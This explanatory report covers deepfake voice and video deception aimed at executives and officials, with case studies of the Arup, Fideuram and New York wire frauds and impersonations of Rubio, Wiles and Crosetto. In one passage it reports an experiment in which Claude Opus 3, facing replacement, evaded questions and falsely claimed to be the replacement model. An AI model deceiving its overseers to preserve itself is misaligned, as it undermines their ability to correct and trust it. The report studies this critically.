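# Deepfakes and AI deception aimed at people who control money, weapons and AI systems

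## How a faked voice or face can lead to a real decision

A deepfake is audio, video or an image that AI has made or altered to show a real person saying or doing something they did not, or an event that did not happen. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, made from recordings of their voice. Both matter most where one person's decision has large effects, such as a decision to release millions from a company account, grant access to secrets, order the use of weapons or give an AI system more freedom. People with this authority mostly act on what others tell them by phone, by email, in meetings and in reports.

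The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fake intimate material made by swapping faces. Academic usage still reflects that origin. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to sort 826 papers and found an explicit or implied definition in 659. Of those, 95.3% described moving one person's identity onto another, and 94.7% described an intent to deceive. A definition limited to swapped identities leaves out fakes that show nobody recognisable, such as a fabricated explosion, which can matter as much to a military commander as a fake boss does to an accountant.

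### Copying a voice

Voice cloning depends on handling the words in speech separately from the qualities that make a speaker recognisable, such as pitch and timbre. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual steps. A neural network trained to tell speakers apart converts a recording into a speaker embedding, a compact set of numbers that serves as a profile of the voice. A second network takes that profile and a written text and predicts how the text would sound in that voice, often as a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies are present at each moment. A third component, the vocoder, turns the prediction into audio of words the speaker may never have said.

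Older voice-cloning methods needed a large database of one person's speech, and the first neural ones had to be retrained for each new voice. Embeddings, which are numerical profiles of a voice, removed the need for retraining. More recent systems work directly from a sample of the voice, without a separate profile. According to *SPADE* (2026), a dataset paper on partly faked speech, three seconds of an unfamiliar speaker are enough to produce a clone that sounds very similar. Sun and colleagues note that quality is still uneven for accents that are rare in the training data, and that background noise carries over from the sample into the clone.

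Cloned voices also handled emotion poorly, because a flat recording tended to produce flat speech whatever the text called for. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes retraining a model to take the speaker's identity from the recording and the manner of speaking from the text. In its listening tests, the retrained model's speech depended less on how expressive the recording was. A recording of someone speaking calmly at a conference therefore limits the clone less than it used to.

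A related technique, voice conversion, starts from a person's speech instead of text. The software keeps the speaker's words but changes the voice to the target's. Voice conversion matters most for phone calls, because the caller can speak instead of typing.

### Replacing a face

Face swapping is the visual counterpart of voice conversion. Someone performs in front of a camera, and the software replaces their face with another person's while keeping the expression, head position, gaze, lighting and background. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a model receives a picture of the person to imitate and the video of the performer. The model starts with random noise in the region of the face and removes it in steps until the face has the identity from the picture and the movements from the video.

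Changing the identity of a face can have little effect on the ordinary measure of picture error. Luo and colleagues took 64 videos and swapped in faces that resembled the original to different degrees. The score for identity similarity changed by more than 0.75, while picture error changed by less than 0.05, and a mild blur produced as much error as a visibly different person. Training a model only to minimise picture error therefore does little to make it get the identity right, so they used a face-recognition network to score the output during training. Voice cloning also relies on recognition software, since its voice profiles come from networks built to verify speakers. This use of recognition software to make imitations is a reason to be wary of automatic voice or face matching as proof of who is on the line.

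The other obstacle was speed. Luo and colleagues started with a model that produced about 1.3 frames a second when it processed whole frames. They reached 20 frames a second on one consumer graphics card, with stable results for up to ten minutes, by generating only the area around the face and relying on the performer's video for continuity.

### What changed when fakes became live

According to *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing* (Alobera, López and Lasa, September 2025), a caller with a cloned voice a few years ago had to either play prerecorded sentences, which cannot follow a conversation, or type each reply into a speech generator, which leaves an unnatural pause. ("Vishing" is phishing by voice call.) Live voice conversion removed both problems. In authorised tests on client organisations, callers from NCC Group, the security company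 that released the paper, used it to obtain confidential information and persuade staff in key operational roles to reset passwords and change email addresses. NCC Group sells such tests and doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the paper shows that the method can work but not how often.

Live video fakes lagged behind voice fakes at that point. Alobera and colleagues had found no live tool that could fake voice and face together as well as they had faked voice alone, and they had trouble keeping sound and picture in sync. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) also described live video fakes as lower in quality than prepared ones. That December, Fortune (2025) published a researcher's forecast that software would soon synthesise whole video-call participants in real time.

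Much of the technology for that arrived during 2026, though in separate pieces. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026) presents a model that holds a spoken conversation in a cloned voice, with no human speaker. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes generating finished clips, with video and matching speech together, from a written description and a short voice sample. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single public photo and a consumer graphics card are now enough to fake a face live.

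Their work also shows why a live face swap is a different kind of threat from a realistic video prepared in advance. A live swap copies the movements of the person driving it, so it can respond when the other party asks the caller to turn sideways, which a prepared video cannot do. Live swaps still have flaws. They flicker, show errors at the edge of the face, lose some of the likeness when the head turns far, and have trouble when something passes in front of the face. Across 108 recorded sessions with six volunteers, the impostors also took longer to complete the requested movements, typically by about a second, but few people on a business call would notice that delay. An Interpol campaign in October 2026 warned that a familiar face or voice is not proof of identity, according to Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (2026).

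### The path from a request to an action

A fake has no effect until somebody acts on it. The decision channel is the process by which a request or report reaches someone with authority, is checked and becomes an action. It has five parts: a requester, a route, an approver, an executor and a check. One person may fill several roles, and a badly designed channel lacks some of these parts.

In an invented but ordinary case, a project manager at a building firm (the requester) needs £80,000 paid to a supplier that has just changed banks. The project manager sends the invoice and the new account details by email (the route). The finance director (the approver) agrees to the payment. Before entering it in the bank's system, an accounts clerk (the executor) rings the supplier on the number already in the firm's records to ask whether the account has changed (the check).

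A fake can enter at nearly every point in the process. An impostor can pose as the project manager and make the request. More simply, the impostor can pose as the finance director and tell the clerk that the payment is already approved, so the real approver never hears of it. An impostor can also exploit the route the request takes. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do* quotes a security consultant, Tracey Hannan-Jones, who expects attackers to send a message, then call, then send a "confirming" email, all under one false persona. To the clerk these feel like three confirmations, but they all come from the same source.

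Impostors can also target the check itself. If the email with the new bank details includes a new phone number for the supplier, a clerk who calls that number to check will reach the impostor. The check therefore needs to go through a contact or route that the requester did not supply and does not control. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future, also speaking to ITPro, recommends extra scrutiny of requests to use a new phone number, leave colleagues out, conceal a transaction or change the beneficiary. Each of the first three bypasses part of the usual channel or keeps away someone who might have objected.

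In the earliest well-known case, in 2019, fraudsters cloned the voice of a German energy executive and phoned the head of the group's British subsidiary, according to *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025) by ICAEW, the English accountants' institute. They used the cloned voice to ask for €220,000 to close an acquisition. The head of the subsidiary was senior enough to send the money, which went to an account in Hungary and then to Mexico. By 2024, fraudsters could fill a video meeting with fake participants, as they did in the fraud against the engineering group Arup.

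Criminals were exploiting weak communication channels to redirect payments before they had AI. In "business email compromise", they pose as a trusted business contact or take over that contact's account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), compiled from complaints by the public, puts losses from this fraud at $3.05 billion in 2025. Losses in all complaints that mentioned AI, whatever the crime, came to $893 million. Investment scams made up $632 million of that, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, which leaves at most about $261 million for all other crimes. Even if all of that were business email compromise, complaints mentioning AI would account for under 9% of its recorded losses. The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low, and victims who never realised that a voice was synthetic would not report it.

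### False senders and false facts

"This is your chief executive" and "missiles have been launched" are both lies a deepfake can support, and they fail against different defences.

The first is a false sender, someone pretending to be another person. Authentication, which means establishing who sent a message, defeats this deception. The employee can stop the fraud by hanging up and calling the chief executive on a number already on file, without having to judge whether the payment is a good idea.

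The second is a false fact, which can get through even when authentication works perfectly. Suppose a duty officer sees a fabricated video of a missile launch, believes it, and reports it up a secure line. The report is wrong even though the officer is real, the line is secure and every code is correct. The commander needs separate evidence about the event, such as data from another sensor or an account from a witness on the spot. Two officers who have watched the same clip count as one source, because their reports have the same origin.

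CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026) includes everyday versions of both. A caller who poses as a friend and asks for a loan is a false sender, and the target can find out by calling the real friend. A manipulated video that circulated before the 2026 US midterm elections showed a supposed former student accusing a Senate candidate in Texas of misconduct. Calling whoever forwarded that video wouldn't reveal that it was fake, since that person may sincerely believe it.

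Many deceptions combine a false identity with a false story. The caller in 2019 used both, and exposing his identity as false would also have discredited his story about an acquisition. But confirming who sent a message doesn't confirm what it says, because a genuine sender can pass on a false fact in good faith. People can also mistake something real for a fake. CBS News also describes an authentic photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed that some internet users thought was fake. For someone whose job is to respond to warnings, dismissing a true one may be as harmful as accepting a false one.

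### Who is doing the deceiving

The deceiver may be a person using AI, as in the documented fraud cases, or an AI system acting for itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts contributed to, describes the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but says systematic data on how common and how serious it is remain limited.

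The same review describes an experiment in which the AI system itself was the deceiver. Researchers told Claude Opus 3, a model from Anthropic, to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that its operators would shut it down and replace it. When asked how a copy of it had come to be on another server, the model answered evasively. When asked where the replacement model had gone, it claimed to be the replacement, faking the sender's identity using only text. The experiment shows that the model could deceive the people in charge of it, but because it was told to defend its goal at all costs, the result gives little evidence of how often a model would do so unprompted.

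In a middle case, a person sets the aim and software conducts the conversation, which is now practical because models can talk in a cloned voice. This belongs with human fraud, since the purpose is still a person's. An AI system with aims of its own would not have to get into an organisation's communications, as an outside fraudster does, if it already drafted the organisation's emails and summarised its reports.

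The defences fall into three kinds. Detectors are programs that estimate whether media was made or altered by AI. Marking at the source attaches a signed record of origin to media, or hides a signal in AI-made media, so that recipients can learn where it came from. Confirmation by procedure requires an independent check or a second person's consent before anyone acts, however convincing the voice or face.

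## Fake executives and lawyers: the Arup, Fideuram and $129 million frauds

Payment fraud has left the clearest record of deepfakes deceiving people with authority, because stolen money has to move through banks and someone eventually notices it is missing. The quality of the evidence varies. Police gave a briefing on the Arup fraud, and the company released a statement. Most public information about Fideuram comes from unnamed sources, and the New York case consists of criminal charges that no court has yet tried.

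### Arup: a video call with one real participant

Arup is a London-based engineering and design group with more than 18,000 employees, known for the Sydney Opera House. In January 2024 someone posing as senior officers of the company contacted a finance employee in its Hong Kong office and asked him to transfer money. The employee was suspicious at first, but put his doubts aside after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other staff. He sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers, as Prakash reported in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (2024). He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. The company began its own inquiry about a week after the first contact.

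Hong Kong police described the call to reporters in early February, before Arup was publicly named. Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan said everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation, according to an AFP report carried by the Hong Kong news site HKFP. The fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used it to imitate their voices. Chan added that the fake videos were recorded in advance and involved no dialogue with the victim.

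According to the police, one of the best-known deepfake video calls was closer to a screening than a conversation. Short retellings tend to leave this out. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses*, for instance, mentions only a call on which the finance chief and several colleagues seemed to appear, which a reader could easily take to be a live discussion.

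Chan was speaking within a week of the first report to police, before any arrest, so later findings could have changed this account. An Arup spokesperson confirmed in May that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, but did not say whether the fakes were live. The state of the technology supports Chan, however, since NCC Group's testers were still struggling to fake a face and voice together in real time about twenty months after the fraud.

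If the videos were recordings, an unexpected question would probably have exposed them, but an employee who joins a meeting to receive instructions from senior managers may not expect to speak much. Prakash recommends asking a suspicious caller to turn sideways or pick up a pencil. Either request would have exposed a recording, but Firc and colleagues found that turning sideways is a weaker test of a live face swap. The check with head office that ended the fraud would have worked against both recordings and live face swaps.

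The call also made the request look more credible to someone who already doubted it, because several colleagues now appeared to have heard the executive's instruction without objecting. Each extra face made the payments look more widely known inside Arup, although the fraudsters had supplied every face.

The 15 transfers averaged about HK$13 million each. Anyone else who saw the payments could have asked about any of them, but the question that exposed the fraud came from the employee himself, after the last transfer.

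### Fideuram: a genuine order based on a false request

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, and manages about €450 billion. In February 2026 its then chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. Someone who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then phoned and confirmed the instruction. Molesini told Fideuram's finance department to arrange the payments, and €95 million ($108 million) went to foreign accounts, mainly in China and Hong Kong.

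This account comes from Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. Corriere della Sera first reported the story, and Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) draws on its reporting for further details. The message asked for money from Fideuram's treasury to save a foreign deal that mattered to Intesa, and the transfers went out within a few hours. The fraudsters had cloned the voice of a real lawyer who was not involved in the fraud. Molesini knew the lawyer and thought he recognised his voice.

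Fideuram soon spotted irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. Authorities in China, Portugal and Italy recovered roughly €53 million. About €36 million is missing, according to Reuters' sources, after passing through a network of accounts and into cryptocurrency. Together these sums fall about €6 million short of the €95 million total, a gap too large to be explained by rounding. Further recoveries, or money that a bank has frozen but not yet returned, might explain it, but this is a guess.

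Only the phone call is known to have involved AI. The fraudsters made the request by text message, so they didn't need to imitate Messina's voice or face. They used the cloned voice in the call to confirm the request, when hearing a familiar voice would matter most.

An Arup employee could have exposed the fraud there by ringing the real chief financial officer. The same check would have failed at Fideuram, because Molesini, the real chairman, believed the transfers were genuine and would have confirmed them to a finance clerk. The clerk's instructions came from the right person with the right authority, so authenticating them would not have stopped the payments. Someone had to check one level higher, by ringing Messina on a known number, or insist on knowing what the payments were for.

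This makes senior people attractive targets even when they don't use the payment system themselves. Finance staff have more reason to question an odd email from outside than an order from their own chairman. In the German energy case of 2019, the target was also a senior person, the head of a subsidiary, but the chairman's order at Fideuram moved more than 400 times as much money.

Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons. Reuters' sources said neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation. One source said Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national living outside Europe for suspected computer fraud.

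### The New York indictment: a false chief executive, then a false lawyer

A federal indictment made public in New York on 5 November 2026 accuses Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan, Guy Sheetrit and others of targeting thousands of victims in a much longer campaign, from July 2024 to February 2026, and taking at least $129 million (Kapko, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, 2026). Authorities arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in Britain between June and September, and US extradition requests were pending when prosecutors announced the charges.

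These are allegations, and all three men are presumed innocent. Sheetrit's lawyers told CyberScoop that their client "has no connection to this matter". They described him as a businessman who advises a range of clients on cybersecurity and technology, and argued that this work alone cannot make him complicit.

Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* describes the alleged method. The group looked for accounting staff with the authority to approve large wire transfers. An employee would receive a message through an electronic signature service, apparently from the company's chief executive, about a confidential deal such as an acquisition, with a request to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The group then called the employee by phone or video, using AI to reproduce the chief executive's voice and in some cases face. The supposed chief executive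 referred the employee to an outside lawyer managing the deal, who was also an impostor and eventually told the employee where to send the money.

Prosecutors say the group generally impersonated real lawyers at major international firms, mostly in their European offices. Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, points out that an employee who searched for the name would probably find a real lawyer at a real firm. The search would not show whether that lawyer was the person on the phone. To check, the employee would have to call the firm on its published number and ask for the lawyer.

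It isn't clear how far the group used AI to play the lawyers. Kapko writes that the group used AI to imitate both executives and lawyers. Biometric Update and Brinsa write that it used AI to imitate the chief executive, while Soall allegedly posed as British lawyers using a handwritten script. Help Net Security quotes a passage from the Justice Department's release that mentions the false lawyers but doesn't explain how the group imitated them. An ordinary human voice would often have been enough, because an accountant in Florida who has never spoken to a particular lawyer in London doesn't know what that lawyer sounds like. Fideuram's chairman did know his lawyer, which is presumably why the fraudsters in that case cloned the lawyer's voice.

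Soall's script, headed "Lawyer Call", included reasons for keeping the deal secret from colleagues, according to Ynetnews' *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*. One was that the company up for acquisition was publicly traded, so disclosing the deal could raise suspicions of insider trading. If an employee asked why nobody else at work knew about the deal, the scripted answer was that the others had not yet signed non-disclosure agreements.

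Both explanations were plausible because real acquisitions of listed companies involve secrecy and signed agreements, so an employee couldn't treat the demand for silence as proof of fraud. An employee who had signed the agreement also couldn't ask a colleague for advice without breaking a promise apparently made to the head of the company.

Katersky's *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies of $129M* lists the exact sums prosecutors give for six thefts. The largest was $11,578,474, from a British financial technology company. A pet food company in Florida, a mutual fund company in Massachusetts, a bank in Rhode Island and hospital systems in Missouri and California each lost between $2.7 million and $5.2 million. Together the six victims lost about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total.

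Those sums allow a rough estimate of how often the method worked. The six losses average $5.3 million. If the others were similar, about two dozen companies paid, out of thousands of targets. Prosecutors may have picked the largest or best-documented cases, so the true average could be lower. Even at a tenth of that average, about 240 victims would account for the whole $129 million. Most attempts must therefore have failed, though the fraud could still have been very profitable. The estimate doesn't show how often the deepfakes themselves were convincing, because it counts both an employee who deleted the opening email and one who grew suspicious halfway through a video call as failures.

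The stolen money went to accounts in at least nine countries, including Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China, and then into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors accuse Hazan and Sheetrit of handling the laundering. The Fideuram fraudsters also used a fake lawyer and converted money to cryptocurrency, but similar methods are not evidence that the same people were responsible.

### The bank payment that never left

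One attempt in the indictment failed only after an employee at a major New York investment bank had authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million. On 8 October 2024 the employee had received an email in the chief executive's name, with a non-disclosure agreement attached and the name of a lawyer to call.

Press accounts disagree about whether the bank lost the money. Kapko lists a New York investment company among the victims, with a loss of $2.8 million. Biometric Update, Ynetnews and IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud Using Fake CEOs* report that the bank's staff stopped the payment. Brinsa, who quotes from the indictment, writes that half a sentence of it describes the back office stopping the payment. The six losses that Katersky takes from the indictment don't include the New York bank, which suggests that it kept its money. Kapko probably mistook an attempted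 theft for a completed one.

A bank's back office processes and settles transactions after someone else has agreed to them. Biometric Update takes the episode as evidence for independent financial controls. The episode shows that a payment can fail even after impostors have completely convinced their target. The script gave the target reasons to keep quiet, but it could only influence people on the calls, and the back office had a part in the payment without anyone having to involve it.

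The episode is weaker evidence for any particular control because the indictment, according to Brinsa, contains no explanation of why the back office stepped in. The staff might have noticed an unfamiliar account, asked for paperwork that didn't exist, or called the real chief executive. A month later, a Rhode Island bank, which probably also had a back office, lost about $2.68 million to the same method. So a separate payments team is not enough unless it has some reason to check a payment again and the power to hold the money while it does.

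Victims who acted sooner kept more of their money. The New York bank stopped its payment before release and lost nothing. Fideuram noticed the fraud after the money had gone, but soon enough for the authorities to recover more than half. In Hong Kong, all 15 transfers had gone through by the time police received a report.

### When the attacker also supplies the confirmation

In each of these cases, the attackers supplied both the request and what seemed to the target like independent confirmation of it. At Arup the confirmation appeared to come from colleagues in a meeting, and at Fideuram from a familiar lawyer on a call. In the New York case, the supposed chief executive called to back up the email, and the supposed lawyer then backed up the chief executive.

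An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an employee thinks an unusual payment request has a 1 in 10 chance of being fraudulent, and asks someone independent who would confirm 95% of genuine requests but only 1% of fraudulent ones. If that person confirms the request, the chance of fraud falls to about 1 in 860. Now suppose the confirmation comes from a lawyer whose number was in the original email. If the request is fraudulent, the lawyer is part of the fraud and will always confirm it. The chance of fraud after the call is still about 1 in 10, however long, detailed and reassuring the call was, because the employee would have heard much the same thing whether or not the deal was real.

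The targeted employee doesn't see the scheme laid out this way. The confirmation comes from a different person, often through a different medium and in a different professional role, and at work those are reasonable signs that two sources are independent. A chief executive and an outside lawyer normally have separate knowledge of a deal. The fraud depends on the employee not asking where the lawyer's name came from.

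The attackers also had to keep their targets from consulting real colleagues until the money had moved. The New York group allegedly used the non-disclosure agreement and the script to maintain secrecy. Published accounts of the Fideuram fraud put more emphasis on urgency and rank, with a deal abroad about to fail and Intesa's chief executive apparently asking for help. At Arup, the attackers faked the colleagues the employee might otherwise have consulted, so as far as he could tell, he had already met them.

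These frauds did not require breaking into the victims' computers. Arup's spokesperson said that the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems, and Ynetnews notes that employees made the transfers themselves in the New York case. Security software that looks for intruders has little to detect when a real employee logs in as usual and sends a payment they believe is genuine, and the bank receives a valid instruction from an authorised customer.

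Brinsa argues that the New York scheme was convincing mostly because of the signature request, the non-disclosure agreement, the borrowed names and the script, rather than the voice cloning. Other criminals have deceived a company with an official email address and no fake voice or face. Forbes Italia mentions a case in which criminals reportedly took over a certified email account belonging to Italy's interior ministry and sent the financial company Revolut a false investigation request. They obtained files on about 700 customers.

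The Arup case is the best evidence that the deepfake itself mattered, because the employee had doubts before the video call and dropped them afterwards. Fideuram's chairman also relied on a voice he thought he knew. Both accounts come at least partly from people who had reason to stress how good the fake was, since being fooled by a convincing imitation is less embarrassing than failing to check a request by phone. Still, an email alone probably could not have reassured the Arup employee in the same way, because a fake voice or face lets a fraudster answer the doubts that a written request raises.

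That is also why recognising a familiar person was a poor check in these frauds. Once targets recognised someone, they stopped looking for other evidence. Brinsa suggests hanging up, ringing the chief executive on a number the company already holds, and having someone who wasn't on the call confirm the receiving account.

### What the loss figures miss

The New York case gives some idea of how complete the FBI's 2025 figures are. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for at most about $261 million in losses outside investment scams. The alleged scheme's $129 million, spread evenly over 20 months, comes to about $77 million a year. If every victim had complained to the FBI and mentioned AI, this one group would account for nearly 30% of the $261 million. Either a few groups are behind much of this kind of fraud, or the FBI's count leaves a lot of it out, or both.

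Gaps are likely, partly because a company abroad may never complain to an American agency. The largest single loss that prosecutors in New York list was a British company's. The fraud against Arup's Hong Kong office was reported to Hong Kong police, and the Fideuram investigation is in Milan. Companies also have reasons to stay quiet. Arup was not publicly named until more than three months after its loss. The Fideuram fraud took seven months to reach the newspapers, and the bank still declined to comment.

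Complaints can also be wrong about whether a fraudster used AI. Victims may fail to recognize a voice clone, particularly if nobody kept a recording, or blame one when a good human mimic fooled them.

Loss figures also exclude the $2.85 million that stayed in New York and the thousands of approaches that failed, so a rising total could mean more attempts, a higher success rate or larger payments.

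Surveys can pick up some of the incidents in which no money was lost. In a survey by the research company Gartner, cited by Help Net Security, 41% of chief information security officers reported at least one deception attempt involving a deepfake on an audio call with an employee in the previous 12 months, and 36% reported one on a video call. This suggests that such calls are no longer rare for large organisations. But these percentages don't show how many attempts each company faced or how convincing they were, and they leave out deepfakes that nobody recognised.

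## Fake officials and fake job applicants seeking access

Some impostors want information, control of an account or a job inside an organisation. Their successes are harder to detect than payment fraud, which leaves money missing. An official who gives an impostor confidential information may never discover the deception. In most publicly known cases, the target grew suspicious and reported the contact, so these cases probably make such deceptions look less effective than they are.

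### The false Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025 someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, set up an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor contacted at least five people outside the State Department, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails on Signal, and one received a text message inviting them to talk there. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes the cable about the incident that the department sent to all its diplomatic posts.

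Signal users choose their own display names, so the name did not prove who owned the account. It looked official because it had the form of a State Department email address, and only the department receives mail sent to its real addresses. A minister who replied by email instead of on Signal would not have reached the impostor.

Voicemail also suits a cloned voice, because nobody expects a recording to answer questions.

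The department inferred from the messages that the impostor "likely" wanted access to information or accounts. TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers* reports that neither the cable nor US officials named a suspect. The cable also covered an email campaign from April 2025 in which someone posing as a State Department official tried to get into the Gmail accounts of think-tank scholars, activists and former diplomats. Security companies attributed that campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, but CBS News describes it as unrelated to the Rubio impersonation, so it is not evidence that Russia was behind the impersonation.

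There is no public evidence that any of the targets believed the impostor. Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, reported that an unnamed official called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". But the State Department can't easily know what a foreign minister said in a private chat, and a minister who had been indiscreet would have little reason to admit it.

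### Susie Wiles and the FBI's warnings

A few weeks before the Rubio account appeared, someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, had begun calling and texting senators, governors and business executives. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in May 2025. The impostor used a different number from Wiles's but seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone, and so had a list of people who might expect to hear from her. Some recipients heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated, and some at first took the texts for official White House requests, according to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*.

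The Independent's *Someone is impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff* gives some of the details that aroused suspicion. The impostor asked questions whose answers Wiles should have known, used phrases unlike hers, and asked one target to transfer cash. None of the reported clues was a flaw in the voice. The impostor also made a more believable request, asking a lawmaker to list people the president might pardon.

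In 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, exchanged a few text messages with another impostor posing as Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. He grew suspicious and reported the contact to security authorities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump’s chief of staff* (2026). He later said there had been "nothing of consequence" in the exchange, as quoted by The Spectator Australia (2026). A White House official told NOTUS that the incident was unrelated to any hacking of Wiles's devices (*UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator*), which leaves open how the impostor reached him.

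Burnham had been in office for less than a month when the story broke, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026). A new leader hears from many foreign officials for the first time and has few earlier messages to compare with theirs. But more experienced British politicians have gone beyond exchanging messages and spoken with impostors. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, David Cameron had a video call in 2024, while foreign secretary, with someone posing as Petro Poroshenko, the former president of Ukraine. Boris Johnson, in the same post in 2018, spent 18 minutes on the phone with someone posing as Armenia's prime minister, a year before the earliest well-known fraud with a cloned voice.

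The FBI first warned in May 2025 that people impersonating senior officials were using texts and AI voice messages to build rapport before trying to get into personal accounts. It dated the campaign to April 2025, but by December it had traced the activity back to 2023. According to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the impostors pose as White House officials, cabinet members, members of Congress and senior state officials. They open with a subject the target knows well and almost immediately suggest moving to an encrypted app.

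The move puts the conversation where the target's office can't see or check it. Some impostors then ask about trade and security negotiations, while others offer a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board. They may go on to ask for a copy of a passport, a wire transfer or a code that gives them the target's contact list.

They also ask for introductions to people the target knows, because an introduction makes the next approach partly genuine. For example, a deceived governor might tell a colleague to expect a call from the chief of staff. If the colleague rings the governor to check, the governor will sincerely confirm it, as Fideuram's chairman would have done.

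The FBI tells people to look for lag in voice calls, distorted hands and odd shadows, but it also warns that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. Its more useful advice is to find the supposed sender's phone number independently and call it.

### Why one Italian businessman paid

In early February 2025, scammers began phoning the offices of some of Italy's richest business families. A man calling himself Giovanni Montalbano, who claimed to be a ministry official in some calls and a general in others, asked to speak to the head of the company about an urgent matter of national security. Targets who agreed then spoke to someone claiming to be Guido Crosetto, the defence minister. He said that Italian journalists had been kidnapped in the Middle East and that the state needed private money to free them. According to Reuters' *Italian police freeze cash from AI-voice scam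 that targeted business leaders* (2025), the impostor said that the government could not be seen to be behind the payments and that the Bank of Italy would refund the money.

The story about kidnapped journalists was false, but it resembled recent news. Only weeks earlier, Italy had secured the release of a real journalist, Cecilia Sala, from a prison in Tehran (D'Alessandro, 2025, *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme*). The supposed need for deniability also gave targets a reason not to ask questions through official channels, much as the non-disclosure agreements did in the New York payment fraud.

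Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, made two transfers totalling a little under €1 million to an account in the Netherlands. The callers then asked him for another million, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025). Moratti told La Repubblica: "It all seemed real. They were good. It could happen to anyone."

The other known targets kept their money. La Repubblica's *Fake Crosetto scam, from Holland to Hong Kong* (2025) reports that most of the calls got no further than a secretary. At the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica, the caller wanted senior management to ring back on a Belgian number, supposedly because the minister was at a NATO meeting, but the company refused. At the pharmaceutical group Menarini, an assistant named Chiara distrusted the call and warned the owners, Lucia Aleotti and her brother. She later contacted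 the minister's office, according to VelvetNews' *La truffa agli imprenditori* (2025). One businessman, a friend of Crosetto, asked him why his secretary had been calling.

Most of the other targets never faced the same test as Moratti, so Moratti was not necessarily more gullible than they were. The Italian reports name ten business families or executives, but only Moratti and Marco Tronchetti Provera of the tyre maker Pirelli are reported to have spoken to the false minister. Tronchetti Provera did not fall for it, according to Corriere della Sera's *Entrepreneurs defrauded under the name of Crosetto* (2025). So one of the ten named targets paid, compared with one of the two known to have heard the voice. Two people are far too few to give a success rate, but the secretaries seem to have protected their employers mainly by keeping them off the phone.

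The secretaries had some advantages. Screening strangers is part of their job, and Aleotti said that Menarini often gets suspicious calls, including one a few years earlier that offered a supposed Caravaggio. They also had to judge the request before anyone famous came on the line. Someone already talking to a minister about hostages risks insulting him, and perhaps endangering the hostages, by checking who he is.

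Checking the caller ID or calling the Belgian number would not have revealed the fraud. The callers used software that made the ministry's number appear on the target's phone, according to La Repubblica's *Fake Crosetto scam, the hunt for money* (2025), and they controlled the Belgian number. Calling the ministry on a number from another source would have exposed them. Moratti did speak to the real Crosetto, but only after paying. The conversation still helped, because Crosetto sent him to the police while the callers were trying other targets and didn't know anyone had noticed. Police found the money in the Dutch account within days and froze it. L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto* describes it as recovered.

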